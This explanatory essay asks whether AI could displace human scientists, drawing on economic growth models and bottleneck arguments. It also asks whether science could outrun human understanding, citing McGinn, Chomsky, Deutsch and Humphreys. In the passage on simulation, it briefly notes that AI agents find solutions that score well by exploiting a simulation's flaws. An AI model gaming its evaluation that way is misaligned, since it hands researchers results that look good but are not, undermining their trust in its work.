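# Will superintelligence take over scientific research, and does some science already exceed human understanding?

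## The question and the terms it needs

Scientists have handed parts of their work to machines since the 1940s, when they first used electronic computers for calculations too long to do by hand. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict how proteins fold, design physics experiments and write mathematical proofs. In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026), a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a computer-code proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and admitted that he did not yet fully understand the proof.

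People who ask where this leads tend to conflate two claims. The first, mostly about the future, is that AI could replace human researchers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The second, about the present, is that parts of science are already beyond what any person can understand.

### Why neither claim implies the other

If AI systems did all the research and also explained it well, people might add nothing to science and still understand more of it than they do now. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn, a physicist who builds programs that design experiments, and Champion, a philosopher, (2026) want someone to build a "Teacher AI" that could do the explaining. It would take a discovery, its own or another machine's, and teach it to people with diagrams, worked examples and exercises, while keeping track of what the student has grasped. Krenn and Champion had seen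 no practical effort to build one, so this is only a possibility.

The reverse case, in which AI replaces no researchers but produces something they do not understand, already exists. Krenn and two colleagues used an AI system to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding stars give off. People chose the problem and could check the designs by calculation, but after half a year of study they still could not say why the designs worked.

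The two claims are logically independent but could still be connected in practice. If machines produced results much faster than today, people would probably leave more of them unread, so evidence for replacement would also be weak evidence for a loss of understanding. It would be weak because much depends on how well the machines explain their results.

### Two scenarios and a story

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) described two stages in which people become less central to science. He called it the "hybrid scenario" when people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part, and the "automated scenario" when machines carry it out completely. He separated the two because they place different requirements on scientific models. In the hybrid scenario, a model must be something that computers can calculate with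 and people can follow. In the automated scenario, people no longer have to follow the model, so there is no reason to keep it understandable to them.

Humphreys thought the automated scenario was more interesting for philosophy, but he expected the hybrid one to last for the near term and wrote about that. He argued that people in the hybrid scenario already face the problem of epistemic opacity while they are still doing scientific work. He used the term for a process whose relevant steps a person does not, or cannot, know.

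An essayist in the magazine Aeon distinguishes the scenarios by who chooses the questions. At present, the essayist argues, people pick the questions, interpret the answers and decide what counts as progress, however much of the calculation they delegate. In the automated scenario, machines would set their own agenda, collect their own data and judge theories by their own standards. They might study questions that no human funder would ever support, such as when the water from a particular snowball left in the mountains will flow past a particular house.

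The essayist then concludes that people would find this science unintelligible because they would lack the inner perspective from which it made sense. This further assumes that the machines could not or would not translate it for us. A system that chooses its own questions might still be able to answer ours. Machines could also do all the research without choosing its direction. Krenn and Champion imagine artificial scientists that explore the universe without human input while people set the broad goals and divide up the resources.

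Both claims are true in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a one-page story by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000), published in *Nature*. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. The superior minds in the story are "metahumans", people who received a gene therapy as embryos. They share findings by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive, and the journals print translations that baffle even the most brilliant human readers.

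Some human scientists have left the field, and the rest now interpret the work of metahumans. They decipher the translated papers, take metahuman devices apart to find the physical principles behind them, and point detectors at a metahuman laboratory under the Gobi Desert. The imaginary editor defends this work as real inquiry that adds to human knowledge, and suggests that people might notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would let an ordinary person gradually become a metahuman.

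The story has become a reference point for people who build scientific AI, and Krenn and Champion believe that science is on the verge of such a world. The story is less bleak than a summary suggests. Humans struggle to follow metahuman science partly because they cannot receive the original reports at all. The interpreters also make progress, and experiments have confirmed one team's reading of ten-year-old metahuman papers on genetics. Human scientists in Chiang's world do almost no original research now, and their understanding is late and incomplete.

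*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2023) opens with Chiang's story and rejects its premise. Norelli, a computer scientist, defines science as the art of explaining nature to humans, so nothing counts as science until someone can put it in language that people understand. He came to this view after building a program that taught itself the board game Othello well enough to challenge a former world champion but could not pass on anything it had learned. By his definition, the automated scenario without explanations would not be science.

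The definition is defensible, but it doesn't settle how far people should trust a machine whose results nobody can explain. If such a machine produced reliable cures, patients would want them whatever philosophers called the activity.

### Superintelligence, displacement, verification, understanding

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, including research. Displacement means that AI does research so well that human work no longer adds to the result. A system could displace the researchers in one field without being a superintelligence. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that skill at solving the hardest mathematical problems carries over to little beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding, so the same model might struggle to plan a wedding.

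Displacement is also different from AI doing most of the work. If AI does 99% of a project and the rest needs a person, that person still contributes to the result and may even be the bottleneck. Chiang's interpreters, by contrast, are displaced even though they are busy all day, because metahuman research would go on unchanged if they stopped.

Verification means establishing that a result is correct, whether or not anyone knows why. Understanding means knowing why it is correct, well enough to explain it, adapt it and predict related cases. A pupil who copies "x = 7" from the back of a textbook can verify the answer by putting 7 into the equation and checking that the two sides are equal, but won't be able to find the new answer if a number in the equation changes.

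For most of the history of mathematics, people had to understand a proof to check it. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written as code, makes it possible to verify a proof without understanding it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), remarked that a proof and its author's understanding of it are now "clearly two quite different things". Other sciences have no equally strict checker. As Hindustan Times points out, no software can certify an unexplained answer in medicine or materials science, so verification is less secure there.

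Krenn and Champion use a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, under which scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without doing the exact calculation. This tests what people can do, which is easier to study than a private feeling of understanding. It rules out the pupil with the textbook. It also rules out the users of an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts every experiment in particle physics, since they would have to go back to the oracle for each new case.

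The answer also depends on how many people must understand a result. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into stages: someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up readably, other mathematicians digest it, and finally the field works it into its standard theory. One expert may understand a result years before the field does. In a large collaboration, the members may together understand a result that no single member could fully explain.

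### Four ways to escape, and two meanings of "beyond"

A result can escape people in at least four ways:

1. It is too long to read, as with the 17 million lines of the first Riemann proof, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* judged too much for any human to digest.
2. Results arrive faster than people can read them, so that any one of them is within reach and the whole pile is not.
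3. It needs concepts that people lack, as general relativity needs concepts beyond the cleverest chimpanzee, to use the comparison in Aeon.
4. It has no short explanation, because the only way to reach it is to carry out the whole computation.

For each of these, "nobody understands it yet" is a different claim from "nobody could". Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every step that matters, and *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. The weaker kind of opacity can end quickly. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that other Anthropic researchers had cut the Riemann code to about 76,000 lines within five days, though even the shorter version was hard to follow.

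"Never" can mean never in principle or only never in practice. A human could in principle understand a proof that takes ten thousand years to read carefully, but no one could do so in practice. Humphreys insists on the practical sense for computer simulations and calls it a fantasy to reason about them as though limits of time and computing power did not exist.

A person may also understand the result of a process without being able to follow the process itself. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Its output would be a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognize turbulence or temperature. Physicists understand temperature without tracking each molecule, so even if no one can retrace a machine's steps, someone may still find a simpler description of the result.

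The four ways differ on these distinctions. Excess length is often a temporary obstacle, unless even the shortest version is too long. There may always be too many results for anyone to read them all, even if a person with enough time could understand any one of them. Missing concepts may be a temporary or a permanent obstacle. Physicists in 1800 lacked the concepts of relativity and their successors learned them, but a chimpanzee never will. Where no short explanation exists, the obstacle lies in the subject matter, so a superintelligence would face it too, and its only advantage would be getting through the long computation faster.

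### What the evidence can settle

Evidence on these questions comes in several kinds, and writers often use one kind to answer a question that only another could decide.

Theory can show what is possible and what follows from given assumptions. Only a theoretical argument could establish that nobody will ever understand a result, because however long people have failed to understand it, they might still succeed next year. A single good explanation of the result would refute the claim. But theory cannot show whether the questions scientists care about have answers that nobody will ever understand. The economic models have a similar limit, since they assume that AI can do certain tasks and work out the effects on researchers.

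A case report of one verified result that no one can explain is enough to show that such results occur. Tao explains that published cases are a poor guide to how common these results are, because developers announce successes and keep quiet about failures. They also often leave out how many attempts a result took, how much human help it had and how much computing it used.

Publication data, such as paper counts and research team sizes, can show whether the load on human readers is growing, but they don't directly measure understanding. A literature can double in size while each paper remains clear to some specialist.

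Controlled tests fix some of the problems with case reports. In the First Proof project, which Tao singles out, mathematicians contribute research problems whose solutions they know but have never posted online, and experts referee the AI systems' answers. This measures how well a system answers a question that a person has chosen and already solved. It doesn't cover choosing the question or getting other researchers to absorb the answer. Scores also become outdated quickly, because each applies only to the models of a particular month.

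AI companies' internal records offer the closest view of automated research in daily use, but the companies decide what to count and profit from impressive numbers. Even an accurate figure for the share of work that AI does would not show displacement, because the result may depend on the part that humans still do.

Forecasts record what informed people expect, which is useful for planning but doesn't establish what will happen. In October 2026 Tao said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050. The proof came five weeks later, as Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. Tao knows the mathematics and the AI tools about as well as anyone, so other experts' dates for the automation of research deserve wide error bars in both directions.

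## Economic and theoretical arguments about AI replacing researchers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI that could replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They focus mainly on how fast the world would change, but their premises also imply that human researchers would soon contribute almost nothing.

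### From human-level AI to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the premise that there is nothing special about the human level of intelligence. Evolution shaped the brain for survival, and people do science with a general reasoning ability that did not evolve for that purpose. They therefore see no reason in principle why machines should stop at the level of the best scientists, even in work that depends on insight. They also see plenty of room for better algorithms. By their rough estimate, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. Much more efficient learning is therefore possible, but the comparison doesn't show whether or when engineers will achieve it.

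A machine researcher would also have advantages over an equally clever person. Training another human expert takes decades, but a company with an expert-level model can run as many copies as its chips allow. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a starting population of 100,000 AI researchers, which would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers after seven doublings. The copies could think faster than people and train in parallel, so they might put the equivalent of a million years of study into a five-year-old branch of mathematics.

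One system could also be expert in many fields at once. Human scientists specialize because nobody can learn more than a small part of existing knowledge, so ideas from one field often fail to reach another. The economist Benjamin Jones agrees in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that this breadth may be an essential advantage of AI, but his model is also the basis for the main objection to the rest of the argument.

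MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends mainly on how fast AI research effort is growing. Better algorithms and training cut the cost of running a model of a given ability about tenfold each year, and the supply of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, while the human research workforce grows by at most 4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort. That figure compares annual growth rates (2,400% against 4%), not the amount of research that AI and people do.

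The 25-fold figure depends on several assumptions. Current trends have to continue until AI does as much research as people do, a point that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps well within one. They assume that companies devote a constant share of their chips to research, and that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research, which they admit is open to dispute. They also assume that companies use all their progress to run more copies of the same model. This last assumption is probably too cautious, since a smarter model may be worth more than extra copies.

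They give two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human research effort. In the conservative one, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, yet research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. (A later passage gives ten billion for this scenario, but ten years of fivefold growth comes to roughly ten million.) In the aggressive one, AI does speed up its own improvement, and research effort grows 25-fold a year, or about 100-trillion-fold over the decade.

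### How research effort turns into progress

Progress does not rise in proportion to effort. To convert one into the other, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *S* is the total amount of research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because researchers duplicate more of one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, so multiplying the number of researchers by 100 makes progress only about 30 times faster.

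The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If β is 0, past discoveries make no difference to the growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 2.4, which economists estimated from the fall in research productivity between 1930 and 2015. At that value, once technology is twice as advanced, the same researchers can improve it at about a fifth of the old rate. Restoring the old rate would take about nine times as many researchers.

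With these values, a research workforce that grows 4% a year improves technology by 1.25% a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take as the normal pace. For technology to improve ten times as fast for a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow 40% a year to offset the increasing difficulty, ending up about 600 times larger. In the conservative scenario, research effort becomes ten million times larger. Even in this optimistic calculation, that makes progress only about thirty times faster than normal, enough for more than 300 years' worth in a decade.

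By the end of that decade, human researchers would supply about one part in seven million of all research effort, so AI would have practically displaced them. But this follows only because *S* adds human and AI effort together as if they were interchangeable and as if research required only thought.

Because research also needs laboratories, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which thinking has a weight of 70% and physical work and equipment 30%, based on the share of American research spending that pays for labour. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, the amount of thinking needed for a century of progress in a decade rises from about 600 times today's to about 10,000 times, which is still far less than ten million.

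### The bottleneck objection

When some tasks become very cheap, the remaining tasks come to make up most of the total cost. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017. They found that growth could stay bounded even as automation spread to nearly every task, because the few tasks left would hold back the rest. Under other assumptions, the same framework produced explosive growth.

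Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks. If AI does 90 weeks of the work 100 times faster and the rest is unchanged, the project takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 weeks, so it runs about 9 times faster. If AI does 99 weeks of the work at that speed, the project takes 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 weeks and runs about 50 times faster. In the 90% case, making the AI even faster hardly helps, since doubling its speed saves less than half a week.

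Benjamin Jones generalizes this in a model with three main quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strict the bottlenecks are. By strictness he means how little a surplus of one task can make up for a shortage of another. The 100-week project is the strictest case, because it needs every task in a fixed proportion. AI helps more if a surplus can partly compensate and the laboratory can move its budget to where it does most good. With an intermediate strictness picked for illustration (θ = −1 in Jones's notation), his formula gives these speed-ups on a fixed budget:

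| Share of the work AI can do | Fixed proportions: AI 100 times more productive | Fixed proportions: AI infinitely productive | Some substitution: AI 100 times more productive | Some substitution: AI infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times | 28 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times | 84 times | 10,000 times |

A superintelligence that could do only 90% of the work might make a project at most ten times as fast. AI may predict a protein's structure very well, for example, but to develop a cancer drug, researchers must also learn how cells modify that protein, find a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects, and test the compound in cells, animals and people.

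The 70–30 formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse use has no such ceiling. In it, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, so ten million times as much thinking multiplies research effort by about 80,000. Under fixed proportions, with the same 30% of physical work unchanged, it would multiply research effort by only 3.3. Much of the disagreement comes from this choice of formula, and there is little evidence to decide it. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers and computing for experiments can replace each other in AI research, but their findings were inconclusive, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

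MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less optimistic equation, in which extra researchers first do the work that is easy to divide up and then mostly wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Multiplying research effort by ten million then raises technological growth to only about 20% a year, about thirteen times the normal rate, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede in a footnote that on this version "the case no longer seems clear".

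Forecasts for the whole economy are similarly divided. According to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) has economic growth reaching 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, partly because automation may come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow for. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the wider gap between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks.

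### Can the slow part be removed?

One reply is that AI will learn to do the rest of the work too. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions are also mental work, so machines could come to make them if there is no barrier to AI at the human level. If AI took over 5 of the 10 weeks of human work in the 100-week project, the speed-up would rise from 9 times to about 17. If AI did everything at the same high speed, the speed-up would be 100 times.

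Machines have also done some of the physical work. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes two robot scientists from a project he helped to lead. Adam investigated yeast genes. It chose experiments that would separate competing hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Eve searched for drugs and used each round of results to pick the next compounds to test. King believes that machines can already do each component of science and that the main problem is combining them. He still thinks people are better at hands-on experimental know-how and at telling important questions from merely tractable ones.

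A laboratory will not necessarily automate a task just because a machine can do it. In Benjamin Jones's model, it does so only when the machine gets more of the task done per dollar than a person would. Automation also saves only the technician's time, since processes such as yeast growth take just as long when a robot monitors them.

A laboratory could instead reorganize its work to need fewer slow steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the data. If the unchanged 10 weeks of the project were all experiments, and better design made four-fifths of them unnecessary, the speed-up would rise from 9 times to about 34 times. Laboratories could also run more experiments in parallel, provided the experiments don't depend on each other's results.

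MacAskill and Moorhouse add that overall progress is an average across fields, so enough progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. This defends the claim about overall progress but weakens the claim that AI would replace researchers, who would lose their role in some fields and keep it in others. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise find that returns differ between fields, for example between data-rich biology and physics, where anomalies are rare. They assume that AI augments researchers, so their model cannot be used to judge whether AI would replace them.

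Simulation might make some experiments unnecessary. Chemists already use it to study how drugs bind to proteins and to predict which battery materials will be stable. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that AI scientists should use simulation to filter ideas, so that laboratories spend their resources on the most promising ones, but not to replace experiments. Simulations are often crude approximations, and AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well by exploiting the flaws. Old data can't always replace experiments either, because correlations found under past conditions are often not enough to predict what a new intervention will cause.

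All three replies are hard to apply to clinical trials. Trials need human volunteers, who are in limited supply, and a patient's body takes time to respond however quickly AI designed the drug. Tomašev and colleagues note that testing a new molecule in stages can take a decade, and that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computational design. AI could make recruitment harder if it produced treatments tailored to small groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer people to draw on.

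Research on human ageing can be slower still. The direct way to find out whether a drug taken at 40 adds years at 90 is to wait 50 years. A blood test that predicted lifespan would shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to check its predictions against real lifespans. Records from earlier generations could help with that check, but they would not show the side effects of a new drug.

In particle physics, the obstacle is equipment. Physicists can test some theories only at a few enormous facilities, which take years to build and can run only a limited number of experiments. Simulations can't replace these experiments, because a programmer would have to put in the laws that the experiments are meant to discover.

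However, slow experiments wouldn't necessarily keep scientists employed. If AI chose the drug, designed the trial and analysed the results, medical research might still take a decade while people contributed only as patients. The bottleneck model is therefore a better argument against AI producing a century of progress in a decade than against AI replacing scientists. People would keep a role as scientists only if the bottleneck were work they do better or more cheaply than machines, rather than time spent waiting for results.

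### Whether AI research can keep accelerating itself

AI research avoids many of these delays, because its experiments run on computers. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But Cunningham and eight other economists show that even if AI did all of the research, progress could still slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if computing power or data runs short.

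They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. This happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster;
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

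Each number is a ratio of percentage changes. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at about 1, because estimates suggest that research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to this score. The product then exceeds 1 only if the second number is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

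Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate of the actual productivity gain is about 9% per index point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points on the index. Spread evenly, that is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated, so the true figure may be lower. By these estimates, the acceleration does not yet sustain itself, although they believe the feedback is getting stronger.

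The conclusion could easily change, because the threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a calculation that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Using that figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that AI progress would become self-reinforcing once AI had automated the research behind it.

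Bottlenecks can also arise within AI research. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, so more or better AI researchers might have to wait for chips. They might also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and starts from the common observation that such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

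Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not extend to other sciences. Cunningham and colleagues think such an acceleration is more likely, in the near term, in tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. AI could then solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while messier fields moved slowly. They also distinguish between research that AI could do as well as people at the same cost and research that it actually does, since slow adoption or regulation might keep people employed for some time.

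### A deadline for physics, and the hurdles after Riemann

In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Cambridge physicist Kent (2026) supposes that humans have perhaps 30 years left to steer fundamental physics before AI takes over, and asks what they should do in that time. In that case, he argues, the only discoveries with a longer-term effect on human welfare would be those that change how AI develops. Finding new elementary particles almost certainly wouldn't do that, but finding physics beyond quantum theory might, because some versions of it would allow far more powerful computers. With a perfect implementation of one such theory, finding the answer to a very hard problem would take little more effort than checking it.

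Kent would much rather people made this discovery while they were still designing AI systems and building in safeguards than left it to AI that designs itself. He gives a 10% chance that nature permits measurements beyond those of quantum theory, a 4% chance that these would make computing much more powerful in theory, and a 1% chance that they would do so in the medium term. A colleague, Renato Renner, has bet 100 cases of wine against Kent's one on whether physics will go beyond standard quantum measurement by 2040.

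Kent argues that even chances a thousand times smaller would justify the research, because so much is at stake. He admits that this kind of reasoning can make almost any remote possibility look urgent. His 30-year figure is a hypothesis, not a prediction derived from evidence, so it doesn't establish whether AI will take over physics. Some of the experiments that interest him, such as tests of whether gravity obeys quantum theory, are also beyond present technology, and an AI physicist would have to wait for them too.

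Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, thinks that intelligence is no longer the obstacle. In November 2026, Business Today reported his view that proving the Riemann hypothesis was harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other major academic field. He wrote that AI still needs "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" to outperform the best people everywhere. By "plumbing" he presumably means connecting AI to the software, instruments and organizations it needs. He sees a precedent in coding. In December 2024 an OpenAI model began to excel at a mathematics competition for teenagers, and over the next two years developers supplied enough specialist knowledge and practical skill for AI to nearly solve coding.

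Wang's argument assumes that problems in every field lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system able to solve the hardest can solve the rest. Understanding AI questions whether mathematical skill carries over to less abstract work, and that doubt applies to this assumption. Coding is also a favourable precedent, since a programmer can run code and see within seconds whether it works. Developers may well be able to supply the know-how and infrastructure in other fields, but in drug development the experiments alone can take a decade.

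## Whether there can be science that humans cannot understand

An AI that got past every bottleneck might still produce science that people could follow. Whether it could find truths that no person could ever understand depends on the limits of human minds and how complicated the world is. Philosophers were debating those limits before anyone built a machine that could do research.

### Minds that lack the concepts

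In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a limit he called cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property of the world, or to a theory, if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of that property or to an understanding of that theory. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and humans things that monkeys can't. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, even though electrons exist. McGinn thinks it would be strange if humans were the one species with no such gaps.

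McGinn describes an imaginary mind that forms ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never think about atoms, so it could never explain anything that atoms explain. It might still notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never find out. McGinn believes that people are in the same position with consciousness. Introspection doesn't reveal how experience depends on the brain. A theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation would also seem to have to tell us what that experience is like, and we apparently can't conceive of that. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem only suggests that we can't, since a new Einstein might still solve it.

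The linguist Noam Chomsky had earlier divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) calls the existence of such mysteries a truism, at least for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also stop it from growing wings, and he expects mental abilities to work the same way. Rats never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers because they lack the concept. A differently built intelligence might find our mysteries as easy as we find that maze.

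This argument makes it likely that human minds have limits, but it doesn't show where they are. The limits might exclude only a few things, such as what echolocation feels like, and humans could still be capable of understanding all of physics.

Chomsky's historical example shows that the answer also depends on what counts as understanding. For Galileo and his contemporaries, a theory was intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a working copy of what it described, with parts that push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without contact. Newton called this an absurdity and looked for a way around it for the rest of his life. Later physicists got used to it and, in Chomsky's account, settled for intelligible theories instead of an intelligible world. Physics therefore passed beyond human understanding by Galileo's standard when Newton published his theory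 in 1687, even though teenagers now understand gravity by the modern standard.

### Having a true theory without grasping it

The philosophers Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn conflates two senses of "understanding". In the representational sense, people understand part of the world when they have a coherent and accurate theory of it. In the psychological sense, they understand a theory when it makes intuitive sense to them. Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, made intuitive sense to astronomers for centuries, but it was false. Physicists use quantum mechanics to predict the behaviour of particles accurately, although perhaps nobody can picture a particle in two places at once.

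McGinn's evidence is mostly that attempts to explain consciousness leave people bewildered. Vlerick and Boudry reply that this shows, at most, that the true theory would feel strange to us. Scientists might find it anyway. Intuitions can also change. Vlerick and Boudry quote a remark that a moving Earth and deadly microbes were once as hard to believe in as quantum mechanics is now.

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks's criterion, that scientists can recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation, falls between the two senses. Physicists meet it for much of quantum mechanics, since they can often tell roughly how an atom will behave before solving any equations. Vlerick and Boudry defend the reach of science, but they allow for a true theory that nobody can grasp, which is close to what people worry AI will produce.

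Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, add that a brain with tools can do more than a brain alone. Nobody can see X-rays or feel gravitational waves, but scientists detect both with instruments (both examples come from an article in The Conversation). Writing and mathematical notation similarly extend memory and reasoning. Since people can keep inventing and combining such aids, *The end of science?* puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that humans can never answer a question, who should show that no possible combination of aids would bring us closer to an answer.

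Nobody could meet this demand, because nobody can survey every future tool, but nobody can show that some combination of tools will always work either. It also matters whether a tool gives its user understanding or only results. Chomsky notes that people can sometimes use instruments to match the navigation of ants and bees. But a sailor with a satellite receiver finds the way home without gaining an ant's sense of direction. If a superintelligence counts as a tool, people with access to one could answer any question it could, but they might understand none of the answers.

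### Universal explainers with limited time

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a person can understand anything that any being can understand. His argument draws on the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He also holds that such a computer can simulate any physical process, which would include a superintelligence's thinking. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited patience can carry out any program by hand. Deutsch concludes that a superintelligence would have no advantage except speed and memory, both of which people can increase with technology.

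Chomsky replies that something infinite can still have limits. He gives the example of English, which has infinitely many sentences, none of them Greek. This is a good answer to the claim as he reports it, that people can make unbounded progress once they have learned to look for better explanations. It is less effective against the argument from computation, because a universal computer is not confined to one language.

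Deutsch's argument has a different weakness. Universality guarantees that a person can follow each step of a computation, but Deutsch also needs people to be able to turn the steps into an explanation every time. A laptop is also universal, apart from its limited memory, and it doesn't understand relativity just because it could simulate Einstein. Nor would a clerk who carried out that simulation by hand, one instruction at a time. Deutsch attributes the ability to find explanations to human creativity, but nobody understands creativity well enough to prove that it has no limits.

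Even if he is right in principle, a human life may be too short to follow some arguments. A person who took in one step of an argument per second, ten hours a day, for 60 years would get through about 790 million steps. A computer performing a billion steps per second would do that in less than a second. If an argument needed a trillion steps and nobody could shorten it, a person would need about 76,000 years to follow it, and the computer would need about 17 minutes. A thousand people could divide up the work and finish in about 76 years, but each of them would have read only a thousandth of the argument.

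Memory may be the tighter limit. A person can write down every step of an argument, but to see why it works, they usually have to think about several parts of it together. People can hold only a handful of new items in mind at once, and the Aeon essay suggests that a superintelligence's science might require someone to consider hundreds of complex things at the same time. Experts partly get around this limit by packing details into a single concept, as a chess player sees a castled king where a beginner sees five separate pieces. But somebody has to find the right concepts first, and learning them can take years.

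Deutsch could answer that people will enlarge their minds. They might then understand everything, but this wouldn't help anyone who hadn't done so, like the ordinary scientists in Ted Chiang's story.

### Opaque for now and opaque by nature

Paul Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time (roughly, the steps that matter for knowing that the result is right). He defines it as *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

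A weather model is opaque to a forecaster who has never read its code. If reading the code would fix this, the opacity exists only in practice. The opacity is essential if the relevant elements include all the trillions of calculations in a run, because no human could go through them all. The second definition doesn't mention a time, since X can't get past the limit by waiting.

Whether something is essentially opaque to X depends largely on what counts as part of X's "nature". Every large simulation is essentially opaque if that means an unaided brain with a normal lifespan, but very little is if it includes any tool that people might one day build. McGinn and his critics disagree about the same question.

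The definition is also easy to satisfy, because one unknown element is enough. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in science, lists epistemic opacity among the shortcomings of current systems, alongside hallucinations and the need for human oversight. Nobody can trace how all the numbers inside a large neural network contribute to one of its answers. But people may still be able to understand the answer, and better methods may make the network less opaque.

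### Three mathematical results

Some results in mathematics and computer science seem to offer firmer evidence, because they concern how short a description, proof or calculation can be for any mind.

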